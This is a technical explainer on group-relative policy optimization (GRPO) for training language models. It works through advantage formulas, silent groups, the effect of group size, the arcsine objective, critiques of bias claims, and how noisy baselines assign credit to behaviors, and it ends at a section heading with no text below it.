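# How Group Size and Baseline Noise Shape What Group-Relative Reinforcement Learning Rewards

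## How group-relative training works, and what makes a prompt ambiguous

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. The model answers the same question several times, and a program scores the answers. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Developers use GRPO and its close relatives mostly for mathematics, programming and other tasks that a program can score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the algorithm. GRPO became well known with a later model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek trained that model with GRPO on rule-based rewards alone, without human-written reasoning examples.

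The credit an answer receives under GRPO depends on the other answers the model happened to give to the same question. With eight answers, the comparison rests on a very small sample, so chance affects the result. Depending on where the uncertainty comes from, these chance effects either average out over thousands of updates or leave the model with unintended habits.

### From marks to updates

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Each complete response has some probability under the current model, and training changes those probabilities.

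In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training step starts with a batch of prompts. The training program samples a group of G responses to each prompt from the current model. A checker then marks each response, by comparing the final answer with a reference answer in mathematics or by running tests in programming. The reward R is 1 if the checker accepts the response and 0 otherwise.

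Next the training program converts the rewards into advantages, one signed number A for each response. For each response, s is the gradient of its log-probability, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises that log-probability fastest. The update for the prompt is the average of A × s over the group. A positive advantage makes its response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of larger magnitude has a stronger effect. The program then samples new responses from the updated model for the next step.

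Group-relative training cannot reinforce a solution that the model never samples. When each response receives a single reward, GRPO also gives every token in the response the same advantage, so a mistake halfway through a solution marked correct is reinforced as much as the step that fixed it.

### The baseline, and why GRPO takes it from the group

The simplest rule, REINFORCE, weights each response by its reward. On average it moves the model in the right direction, but individual updates vary widely. If the model solves a prompt nine times in ten, nearly every sampled response gets a weight of 1 and is made more likely, while the rare failures get a weight of 0 and contribute nothing to the update. Subtracting 0.9 from each reward gives accepted responses a weight of +0.1 and failures a weight of −0.9.

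The subtracted number is the baseline. It reduces the scatter of the updates without shifting their average direction, provided that it does not depend on the response it applies to. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so when every response is raised by the same weight, the gains and losses cancel on average. *Back to Basics* (2024), a study of REINFORCE-style methods for learning from human preferences, builds on this property.

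A natural choice of baseline is the model's expected reward on the prompt, which for binary rewards is its success rate p. But p is not known in advance. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the prompt and the text so far. *DeepSeekMath* objected that the critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It also objected that the critic is hard to train to be accurate at every token, since the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

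GRPO does away with the critic and uses the mean reward of the group. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

However, the group mean uses only the G responses sampled for the current prompt, while a critic uses what it has learned from other prompts and earlier steps. For a prompt with p = 0.5 and a group of 8, the standard error of the group mean is about 18 percentage points.

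The original objective also includes clipping and a KL penalty. Once an update has moved a token's probability by more than a set fraction, commonly 20 percent, in the direction the advantage favors, clipping removes the incentive to move it further. The KL penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to pull the model back toward a frozen reference copy.

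Neither term matters much for how GRPO assigns credit within a group. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the probabilities have not yet changed, and *Back to Basics* found it active less than 5 percent of the time in its runs. It does, however, restrict unlikely tokens more than likely ones. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that under a 20 percent limit a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. Its training recipe therefore raises the upper limit to 28 percent.

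This kind of training has largely stopped using the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps a model in the region where a learned reward model scores accurately, whereas a rule-based checker isn't limited to such a region. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that many reasoning recipes switch the penalty off. Some keep a small one, such as *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), which uses a coefficient of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*.

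Where the KL penalty remains, it can have unexpected effects on prompts that supply no other training signal. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, ran GRPO on four olympiad problems that their model could not solve. Every advantage was zero, so only the KL penalty influenced training, and the model soon converged to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that shorter responses incur a smaller penalty.

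### Leave-one-out, Dr. GRPO and DAPO

The GRPO baseline has a flaw that looks serious and turns out to be harmless. Each response's own reward is part of the mean, so an accepted response raises the bar against which the formula measures it. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the method that *Back to Basics* advocates, avoids this by comparing each response with the mean b of the other G − 1 rewards. The difference comes to a constant. The group's rewards add up to R + (G − 1)b; divide by G to get the group mean, subtract that from R, and the result is

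R − group mean = ((G − 1)/G) × (R − b)

With eight responses, including a response's own reward in the baseline shrinks every advantage to seven eighths of its leave-one-out value. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for this. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and Bay and Yearick's *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) both derive the same identity.

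Dividing by the standard deviation weights prompts differently, because the divisor varies from prompt to prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses get the same mark. Its replacement, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO also drops the original objective's division by response length. That division softens the penalty on long wrong responses, so the model drifts toward writing longer ones.

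DAPO keeps the standard-deviation division but changes which groups enter the update. If the checker accepts all G responses or rejects all of them, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so such a silent group contributes nothing. DAPO discards silent groups and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups, which have at least one accepted and one rejected response. The concern is that the model fully solves more prompts as training proceeds, leaving less signal in a batch of fixed size. Adding this step last, after several other changes, raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, from 42 to 50 percent. The step does not help with hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that a prompt the model rarely solves will usually produce a silent group and be discarded, which shifts training toward problems of medium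 difficulty.

Later recipes combine these parts in different ways. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, describes subtracting the mean without dividing, discarding silent groups and refilling the batch. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, also skip the division and drop silent groups, and they use no KL penalty. The label "GRPO" is therefore a poor guide to which formula a training run used to compute advantages, and many effects of small groups depend on that formula.

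### Eight responses, worked through

With binary rewards the GRPO advantage reduces to a function of two numbers, the group size G and the correct count k. The mean is k/G. Because a reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, the variance is k/G − (k/G)², which is k(G − k)/G², and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. An accepted response sits (G − k)/G above the mean and a rejected one k/G below it. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives

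- accepted: √((G − k)/k)
- rejected: −√(k/(G − k))

Fatemi and colleagues arrive at these values, as do Bay and Yearick. The values for a group of eight are listed below, alongside the undivided Dr. GRPO advantages.

| Correct count k | GRPO, accepted | GRPO, rejected | Dr. GRPO, accepted | Dr. GRPO, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.750 | −0.250 |
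| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

The advantages in a group always sum to zero. In a group of eight with one correct response, that response gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. When seven responses are correct (k = 7), the one wrong response gets −2.65 and the correct ones get +0.38 each.

In the GRPO column, the same accepted response earns +2.65 when every other response in its group failed, +1.00 when the group is evenly split, and +0.38 when only one other response failed. Dr. GRPO also subtracts the group mean, so its value for an accepted response depends on the group too, falling from 0.875 to 0.125 over the same rows.

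Some small differences between implementations don't change this pattern. DAPO scores a wrong answer −1, while most others score it 0, but the division cancels any change of scale, so DAPO's advantages match the table. Without the division, they would double. For silent groups, the formula gives zero divided by zero. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) sets the advantage to zero in this case, and other code adds a tiny constant to the divisor, with the same result.

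### Four reasons for an ambiguous mark

The marks in a mixed group differ, but we can't tell why from the group alone. A prompt can be ambiguous for at least four different reasons, and collecting more responses straightforwardly helps with only one of them.

The simplest source of ambiguity is a model that succeeds only sometimes. Fatemi and colleagues picked three sets of AIME problems and drew 64 samples per problem; the average success rates of the sets were 0.375, 0.25 and 0.16. On a problem with a success rate of 0.25, a group of eight responses contains two accepted ones on average. By the binomial distribution, 31 percent of groups contain exactly two, 10 percent contain none, and 11 percent contain four or more. Even if every response is graded correctly, the mix of responses that a good one is compared with varies from group to group. In larger groups, the share of accepted responses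 tends to be closer to the model's success rate on the problem.

A wrong method can also produce the right answer. For example, cancelling the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* uses a checker that awards 1 whenever the response contains the correct final answer, so this cancellation would score the same as sound arithmetic. Such a response may be a lucky guess, with no reasoning behind the answer, or a flawed positive, with faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* tried using a second model to score each step of a solution, but the quality of the training is then limited by the accuracy of those scores. Grading only the outcome is still current practice. In all five of Mehta and Chen's datasets, grading covers the final answer or the final state of the task and never the reasoning. Extra samples do not help with this problem, because they improve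 the estimate of how often the checker accepts a response, not of how often the reasoning is sound.

Sometimes the outcome is random. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, asked a model for the probability that disturbing a given gene would have a strong effect on a cell, and used results from real experiments as the answers. A forecast of 70 percent can be correct even when the effect does not appear. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed result, so the table above does not apply directly, but the group comparison works the same way. All the responses in a group are scored against the same recorded result, so a larger group does not reduce the randomness in that result. Only more results on similar questions can average it out. Bereket and Leskovec found that dividing by the standard deviation pushes models toward overconfidence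 on such questions.

The remaining case is an answer that the checker cannot verify. A formula in an unexpected form may be correct and still earn 0 because the checker failed to parse it. To avoid this, DAPO rewrote its dataset so that every answer is an integer. Where a problem had an answer of the form (a + √b)/c, it changed the question to ask for a + b + c. DAPO also found that sound reasoning was penalized when it ran past the length limit. Leaving those cut-off responses out of the update raised the model's AIME score from 30 to 36 percent. Expressions of doubt can also lose reward. In Mehta and Chen's chart-reading tasks, a response that offers two values scores zero, even if one of them is right and the chart is hard to read. This rule stops a model from collecting rewards by listing candidates, but its errors are always in the same direction, so drawing more samples does not correct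 them.

### Group sizes in use

Bay and Yearick say developers usually fix the group size before training, often at 8 or 16, and choose it more "by convention" than by calculation. Published settings from 2025 and 2026 support this.

DAPO, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) all use groups of 16 responses per prompt. The tool-calling study and *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) use 8. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) also uses 8, citing consistency with recent work and the compute that larger groups require. *ZGCM-1* (2026) explored both sizes, with 16 responses to each of 24 problems in one setting and 8 to each of 384 in the other.

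Some papers use smaller or larger groups. Bereket and Leskovec trained on four responses per prompt in their gene experiment, and so did *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026). *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, uses 32 because early runs with 8 were less stable. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) includes runs with 64 and 128, which it treats as ample. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question in 2024, so the usual group has shrunk considerably since then. Longer outputs are probably a large part of the reason, because each response takes more compute. *DeepSeekMath* capped its outputs at 1,024 tokens, while *ZGCM-1* allows 65,536.

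However, each update combines many groups, which *Right Makes Might* (2026) notes are needed for a stable gradient. The dataset-mismatch study, for example, uses 256 prompts with 8 responses each, or 2,048 responses in all. Each of the 256 group means is a rough estimate, but much of the noise cancels in the sum when their errors point in unrelated directions. A larger batch does not remove errors that point in the same direction.

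## How group size decides which prompts teach and how strongly

Each advantage computed above weights a single response. The weighted sum over a group is the prompt's whole effect on the model, and it has a simple form when rewards are binary.

Take a group in which the checker accepts k responses and rejects G − k. As before, s is the direction of parameter change that makes a response more likely. Write s̄₊ for the average of s over the accepted responses and s̄₋ for its average over the rejected ones. Each accepted response has the advantage √((G − k)/k), so the k of them together contribute

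(1/G) × k × √((G − k)/k) × s̄₊ = (√(k(G − k))/G) × s̄₊

The rejected responses contribute the same factor times −s̄₋. The update for the prompt is therefore

update = (√(k(G − k))/G) × (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity because the factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It remains as a multiplier even though GRPO divides by it. Subtracting the mean alone, as Dr. GRPO does, gives the factor k(G − k)/G², which is the standard deviation squared, so dividing by the standard deviation still leaves one power of it.

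The squared version can also be understood in terms of pairs. A group with k accepted responses contains k(G − k) pairs of one accepted and one rejected response, and only those pairs carry information about what the checker accepts. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) base their analysis in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* on this pair structure, proving that the GRPO gradient is a U-statistic, a type of average taken over pairs of observations.

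In a group of eight, the GRPO factor is 0.33 with one accepted response, 0.43 with two, 0.48 with three and 0.50 with four, then falls symmetrically as more are accepted. A lone accepted response has an advantage of +2.65, but its group has a smaller factor than an evenly split one. Bay and Yearick describe the factor as the length of the update, which is exact only in a model with one parameter. In a real model, the length of s̄₊ − s̄₋ also varies, and when only one response is accepted, s̄₊ comes from that response alone.

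### Silent groups

When k is 0 or G the factor is zero. For a prompt with success rate p, the chance of such a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The chance that all eight responses in a group get the same reward is under 1 percent at p = 0.5, 43 percent at p = 0.1 and 66 percent at p = 0.05. (*Reinforce-Ada* gives 19 percent for eight responses at p = 0.1, but that is the figure for sixteen.) The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the model solves 95 percent of the time produces groups with identical rewards as often as one it solves 5 percent of the time.

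How much this matters depends on the mix of prompts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each with a solve rate from 64 attempts by Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 59 percent of groups would be silent at G = 4, 44 percent at G = 8, 32 percent at G = 16 and still 17 percent at G = 64. When they drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts, 43 percent were silent, close to the formula's 44 percent.

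They also describe 11.2 percent of the problems as giving no training signal at any group size, because the model solved them either 0 or 64 times out of 64. That claim is too strong, since a problem with a true success rate of 2 percent has a better than one-in-four chance of showing no success in 64 attempts. In *Reinforce-Ada*, a small Qwen model tested on a different set of mathematics prompts answered 26.5 percent correctly with one attempt each, but solved 81.3 percent at least once with 256 attempts. Many prompts that get no correct answer in a group of eight can therefore be solved, but only rarely.

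### What the division does to the objective

So far we have treated k as given. To find what training pushes toward over many groups, we average the update over the values of k that chance produces.

Let ∇p be the direction that raises the prompt's success rate fastest. The success rate is the total probability of all acceptable responses, so the average of s over accepted responses is ∇p/p. For rejected responses it is −∇p/(1 − p), since their total probability falls as p rises. The expected contrast s̄₊ − s̄₋ is the sum ∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p), or ∇p/(p(1 − p)), and it is the same for every mixed group, whatever its k. Hence

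expected update = (average factor) / (p(1 − p)) × ∇p

Without division by the standard deviation, the average factor is the mean of k(G − k)/G², or ((G − 1)/G) × p(1 − p). The p(1 − p) cancels, leaving an expected update of (G − 1)/G times ∇p. For a group of eight, that is seven eighths of ∇p on easy and hard prompts alike, so Dr. GRPO's expected update directly increases the average success rate. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of how to sample responses when training agents, proves the same formula for the expected update.

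With the division, the average factor in a very large group approaches √(p(1 − p)), and the expected update approaches ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives 2 arcsin √p as the objective that GRPO maximizes in place of p. This function is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Raising one prompt's success rate from 0.05 to 0.15 increases the objective 1.7 times as much as raising another's from 0.45 to 0.55, although the two gains in success rate are equal.

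Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other rescaling, to p itself as the target. With a single prompt, the choice doesn't change the goal, and a model flexible enough to solve every prompt perfectly would reach the same optimum either way. Davis and Recht compare this to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers. But real training stops well short of that optimum, and its prompts share parameters, so the weights still affect which prompts improve first.

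The arcsine is also a large-group result, and groups of eight still differ from it noticeably. The table gives the weight on ∇p, calculated from the formulas above. The weight is the same for success rates p and 1 − p.

| Success rate p | Silent groups, G = 8 | Dr. GRPO, G = 8 | GRPO, G = 8 | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.875 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 6% | 0.875 | 1.96 | 2.18 |
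| 0.1 | 43% | 0.875 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.875 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.875 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

A prompt with p = 0.01 gets five times the weight of one with p = 0.5 in very large groups, but only 1.4 times the weight in groups of eight. The weight cannot exceed √(G − 1), because that is the largest advantage possible in a group of size G. For a group of eight, this limit is 2.65.

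The effect disappears at G = 2. A mixed pair always has one accepted and one rejected response, so the advantages are +1 and −1 with the division by the standard deviation and +½ and −½ without it. The division only doubles every update. At G = 3 it also scales every update equally, because the standard deviation is √2/3 whether one or two responses are accepted. The divisor can differ between mixed groups only when G is at least 4.

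Changing only the scale of the gradient has little effect in practice, because AdamW, the usual optimizer, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that, without a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves AdamW's updates unchanged as long as a small stabilizing term in the optimizer is negligible. The same argument applies to the constant factor (G − 1)/G, but not to weights that differ between prompts.

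Binary rewards also limit how much the divisor varies between groups. In mixed groups of eight, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so the largest divisor is only about 1.5 times the smallest. Continuous rewards don't set such a minimum. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, note that group standard deviations can then differ by orders of magnitude, so dividing by them can magnify tiny reward differences within a group. For their simulated control tasks, they mainly used the version without division.

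### How large a group has to be

Bay and Yearick turn the gap between a finite group and the arcsine limit into a rule for choosing G. The observed share k/G scatters around p with variance p(1 − p)/G. The standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) is a curve that bends downward, so scatter in k/G lowers its average. Expanding to second order, a group of size G achieves a fraction of about

1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

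of the large-group update. To keep the shortfall below ε, the group needs

G ≳ 1/(8εp(1 − p))

For a 5 percent shortfall at p = 0.5 the rule gives 10 responses, and the exact answer is 11. At p = 0.05 it gives 53 and the exact answer is 69, because the expansion underestimates the damage from silent groups. At the conventional G = 8, a prompt with p = 0.5 achieves 93 percent of its large-group update and a prompt with p = 0.05 only 54 percent. (The second figure is 2.47/4.59 from the table.)

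This rule measures how large a group must be for dividing by the standard deviation to have its full effect. Bay and Yearick conclude that a uniform group size gives too few samples to the hardest and easiest prompts. That conclusion assumes that the goal is to achieve the full arcsine objective, and there is no particular reason to want all of it. Under Dr. GRPO, the achieved fraction is (G − 1)/G on every prompt, so there is no imbalance between prompts for the rule to correct. The rule also leaves out the noise of the update and the compute needed for sampling, which matter at least as much in choosing G.

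Zhou and colleagues look for the group size that produces the best trained model. For a given dataset and model, they derive a single optimal size that does not depend on the training budget or the number of steps. This result and Bay and Yearick's can both be right, because Bay and Yearick study what each prompt needs rather than the best single setting for all prompts.

Bay and Yearick also tested their formulas in a simulation of 6,000 prompts. They modeled each prompt as a single adjustable number that sets its success rate, with starting rates that follow the Big-Math distribution. They ran 150 steps with groups of eight under GRPO, Dr. GRPO and a version of DAPO. The share of silent groups rose toward one as the simulated model mastered more prompts, and it followed the formula almost perfectly (R² = 0.999). This agreement was almost guaranteed because the simulation draws its marks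 from the same binomial distribution used in the formula.

At G = 8, 17.0 percent of GRPO's total update came from prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 14.3 percent for Dr. GRPO. For very large groups, the Big-Math distribution implies 24.7 percent for GRPO and 13.9 percent for Dr. GRPO. Most of the shift toward extreme prompts that the arcsine predicts is therefore absent at G = 8.

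By the end, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest had a mean success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick attribute this gap to the extra weight GRPO puts on hard prompts, but some of it may come from GRPO's larger steps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is at most ½ for binary rewards, so at an equal learning rate each of its steps is at least twice as long. The simulated prompts also share no parameters, so unlike in a language model, progress on one can't help or harm another.

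### Are group-relative advantages biased?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that small groups give biased estimates of a response's advantage, and that the bias depends on difficulty. If so, the problem would be more serious than noise.

Their main theorem compares the advantage without the division, R − k/G, with R − p, the advantage a response would get if the baseline were the true success rate. The theorem assumes binary rewards and independent responses, and it applies only to mixed groups. In those groups, R − k/G is on average too low when p is below ½, correct when p is ½, and too high when p is above ½.

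The reward cancels from the comparison, so the theorem is really about the average baseline in mixed groups. Yang and colleagues derive its value:

(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

When a prompt's success rate is p = 0.1 and the group size is G = 8, every response is wrong in 43 percent of groups, and the baseline is 0. All-correct groups almost never occur, so the other 57 percent are mixed. Since the baseline averages 0.1 over all groups, it must average 0.1/0.57, or 0.176, over the mixed ones, which is nearly twice the true success rate. For any p below 1/8, every mixed group of eight overstates the success rate, because it has at least one correct response and therefore a baseline of at least 1/8.

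The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' further claim that the bias can make a model learn too little from hard prompts and exploit easy ones too much. Their formulas for accepted and rejected responses show why. To correct the bias, they propose HA-DW, which reweights advantages by difficulty.

On the p = 0.1 prompt, an accepted response in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.7875, where the true baseline would give 0.9. The shortfall comes from counting a response's own reward in the baseline, which shrinks advantages uniformly and isn't specific to rare successes. To four decimal places, 0.7875 is seven eighths of 0.9. Restricting attention to mixed groups has almost no effect here, since the chance that the other seven responses are all correct too is one in ten million.

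The restriction to mixed groups does affect rejected responses. Their average advantage in those groups is −0.168, a larger penalty than the −0.1 they would get from the true baseline. However, 48 percent of rejected responses to this prompt fall in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero. With those zeros included, the average is −0.0875, again seven eighths of the −0.1 target.

The expected update comes out the same way. As derived above, without the division it is (G − 1)/G times ∇p when silent groups count as zeros. For the p = 0.1 prompt, the average update from a mixed group is therefore 0.875/0.57, or 1.54 times ∇p. Mixed groups on hard prompts produce larger updates than the true gradient, and this exactly makes up for the silent groups. Yang and colleagues state that their theorems do not make the baseline biased over all groups, so it does not follow from the theorems that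 hard prompts are undertrained.

Correcting the baseline only in mixed groups would introduce a small distortion. If the training program used R − p in mixed groups but still skipped the silent ones, it would lose the penalties that an all-wrong group should have carried. The expected update would be 0.95 times ∇p at p = 0.1 and 0.99 times ∇p at p = 0.5, whereas the ordinary group mean gives 0.875 times ∇p at both.

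Whether GRPO underweights hard prompts depends on the objective used as the reference. Yang and colleagues prove that, with the standard-deviation division and p below 1/G, an accepted response in a mixed group gets a smaller advantage on average than it would in a very large group, where it would get (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.1 the large-group advantage is 3.0, but no response in a group of eight can get more than 2.65. This is the same shortfall from the arcsine objective that the group-size law describes. Relative to the plain success rate, however, GRPO at G = 8 gives the p = 0.1 prompt more weight than the p = 0.5 prompt, 2.33 against 1.86.

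Experiments give some support for treating the group mean as more noisy than biased. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO at many batch sizes, reasoning that a larger batch reduces noise but not bias. PPO generally did better at small batches. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, GRPO outperformed the PPO variant that relied most on its critic from 1,024 responses per update onward, and it matched the other two. An estimator with a large bias would not catch up this way. The test is indirect, though, because GRPO also divided by the group's standard deviation in these runs and PPO has biases of its own.

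### When selecting mixed groups changes the objective

The zeros from silent groups keep the undivided update in proportion. Whether discarding those groups disrupts that proportion depends on what replaces them.

Suppose the training program resamples each prompt until its group is mixed. Every prompt then contributes one mixed group, and the theorem's condition always holds. Without the division, the weight on ∇p becomes (G − 1)/G divided by the chance of a mixed group. For groups of eight, this is 0.88 at p = 0.5, 1.54 at p = 0.1, 2.60 at p = 0.05 and 11.3 at p = 0.01. Both hard and very easy prompts gain weight. At G = 2 the weight is exactly 1/(4p(1 − p)), so training performs gradient ascent on the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the success rate.

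When selection holds the number of mixed groups per prompt fixed, the higher baseline in mixed groups comes with a real change in what training favors. Hard prompts gain influence, which is the opposite of the change Yang and colleagues warn about.

Some methods make this kind of change on purpose. Davis and Recht show that sampling one prompt until it yields a set number of correct responses, then training on only those, performs gradient ascent on log p. *Reinforce-Ada* also samples until a stopping rule is met, which draws more samples for harder prompts because one correct response takes 1/p attempts on average. One version stops after 16 correct responses, another after 8 correct and 8 incorrect, and both cap the total number of samples. It then trains on a small subset of fixed size and divides the update by the estimated success rate to restore the weight lost in trimming. Bay and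 Yearick's simulated version of DAPO also appears to resample the same prompt. It learned fastest of the three methods, probably in part because of the reweighting, but it also drew 3.5 times as many samples.

DAPO itself refills the batch with other prompts, which gives a different result. In a dataset where half the prompts have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.5, groups of eight are mixed 57 percent of the time on the p = 0.1 prompts and 99 percent of the time on the p = 0.5 prompts. The refilled batch therefore contains 36 percent p = 0.1 prompts and 64 percent p = 0.5 prompts. But each mixed group contributes 1.54 times ∇p on average for a p = 0.1 prompt and 0.88 times ∇p for a p = 0.5 prompt. Multiplying each share by its average contribution gives 0.56 for both, because the chance of a mixed group multiplies the share and divides the average contribution, so it cancels.

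In *Prompts Live on an Arc*, Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that, for GRPO with the division, filtering out silent groups after sampling leaves the objective unchanged and only rescales the update. This weakens the objection from *Reinforce-Ada* that DAPO shifts training toward problems of medium difficulty. The makeup of the batch does shift that way, but the expected balance between prompts does not change, because a discarded silent group would have contributed nothing. The objection still holds in that refilling does not help find the rare successes on a hard prompt.

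Refilling gives each batch more usable groups. Okonkwo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 300 updates with and without it. Refilling raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.8 to 36.5 percent, but it took 2.94 times as many responses. The gain probably comes from less noise per update, since the expected update direction is the same either way.

The cancellation holds only if the choice among mixed groups doesn't depend on anything else about the prompt. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a recipe for training models to write database queries, comes close to meeting this condition. It draws twelve times as many candidate prompts as it needs from a shuffled pool, samples 16 responses to each, and fills the batch from the mixed groups. If too few groups are mixed, it leaves the remaining places empty. A program that kept whichever groups finished first would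 favor prompts with short responses.

Choosing prompts based on past success rates, before sampling responses, changes the objective. A prompt that enters the batch twice as often gets twice the weight, and nothing in its later groups offsets that. *Prompt replay* (2026) warns that training only on prompts of intermediate difficulty removes any penalty for getting worse at prompts the model has already solved, so it draws a share of each batch from the whole dataset. Okonkwo and colleagues use the effect deliberately, with a sampler that favors prompts near a target success rate and gradually moves that target toward harder ones. In the same 300-update comparison, training with this sampler reached 37.6 percent with 1.25 times as many responses as ordinary GRPO.

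## What noise in the baseline does to the credit a behavior receives

The balance between prompts determines which questions a model learns from, but what it learns from them depends on which behaviors get credit. A behavior here is any recurring pattern in how the model answers. For example, a model may check its result in some responses but not others, or solve some equations by substitution and others by elimination. Training reinforces whole responses, so it strengthens or weakens a behavior through the responses that show it.

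Suppose every response in a group shows either behavior A or behavior B. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of responses showing each, and let a and b be the shares of them that the checker accepts. The group mean is (n_A × a + n_B × b)/G. The average advantage of an A response is a minus this mean, which works out to (n_B/G) × (a − b). Adding up all n_A of them gives

net push toward A = (n_A × n_B / G) × (a − b)

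The push toward B is the same number with the opposite sign. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of each push but not its sign. So in every group, the model moves toward whichever behavior had the higher success rate in that sample.

The comparison is between acceptance rates, so a behavior doesn't need many accepted responses to be favored. For example, if a group of eight has one A response, which is accepted, and seven B responses, of which four are accepted, the net push is 0.375 toward A because its acceptance rate is 100 percent and B's is only 57 percent. With three or more behaviors, A's average advantage still exceeds B's by the difference in their acceptance rates, a − b.

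In a simple model with one adjustable number per behavior, the update adds exactly the net push times the learning rate, divided by G, to A's number. The formula is an approximation for a real language model because its behaviors share parameters.

### How often chance favors the worse behavior

Let A succeed 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, and let a group contain two responses of each. The checker accepts zero, one or two of the A responses with probabilities 0.16, 0.48 and 0.36. For B the probabilities are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. B comes out ahead if the accepted counts for A and B are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, so the chance of a push toward the worse behavior is

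0.16 × 0.48 + 0.16 × 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.16 = 0.18

The same calculation for larger groups gives the other rows below.

| Responses of each behavior | Push toward A | No push | Push toward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 35% | 18% |
| 8 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| 32 | 93% | 3% | 4% |

Increasing the number of responses showing each behavior from two to eight lowers the rate of wrong pushes only from 18 to 14 percent. Most of the benefit comes from ties becoming correct pushes. Even with 16 responses in the group, about one push in six goes the wrong way.

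The table fixes the number of A and B responses, but in training those numbers also vary by chance. If the model uses A and B equally often, on average one in eight groups of four responses contains only A or only B, and so gives no comparison between the two.

### Why the errors cancel on average

The average of a − b is 0.2 in every row of the table, because each sampled success rate is correct on average. If the model shows A with probability π, and the true success rates are p_A and p_B, the average push per response is

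((G − 1)/G) × π(1 − π) × (p_A − p_B)

On average, the credit favors the better behavior at any group size of two or more, though the factor (G − 1)/G weakens the signal in small groups.

The total number of responses matters more than how they are divided into groups. The estimated difference in success rates has a standard deviation of 0.24 whether it comes from four groups with two responses of each behavior or one group with eight of each. Across 256 groups of four, the average difference is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the whole batch is very unlikely to push toward B. This assumes that A has the same lead on every prompt. If a behavior matters for only a handful of prompts, the noise is averaged over far fewer responses.

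The argument also applies to dividing by the standard deviation. As shown earlier, making accepted responses more likely raises the success rate on average, and so does making rejected ones less likely, however many responses are correct. Any rule that uses only the marks to give accepted responses positive weights and rejected ones negative weights therefore raises the prompt's success rate on average. These rules can differ in how much weight they give each prompt. If A helps on hard prompts and hurts on medium ones, those weights can decide which behavior training favors overall, and more sampling will not remove this effect.

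### When early luck persists

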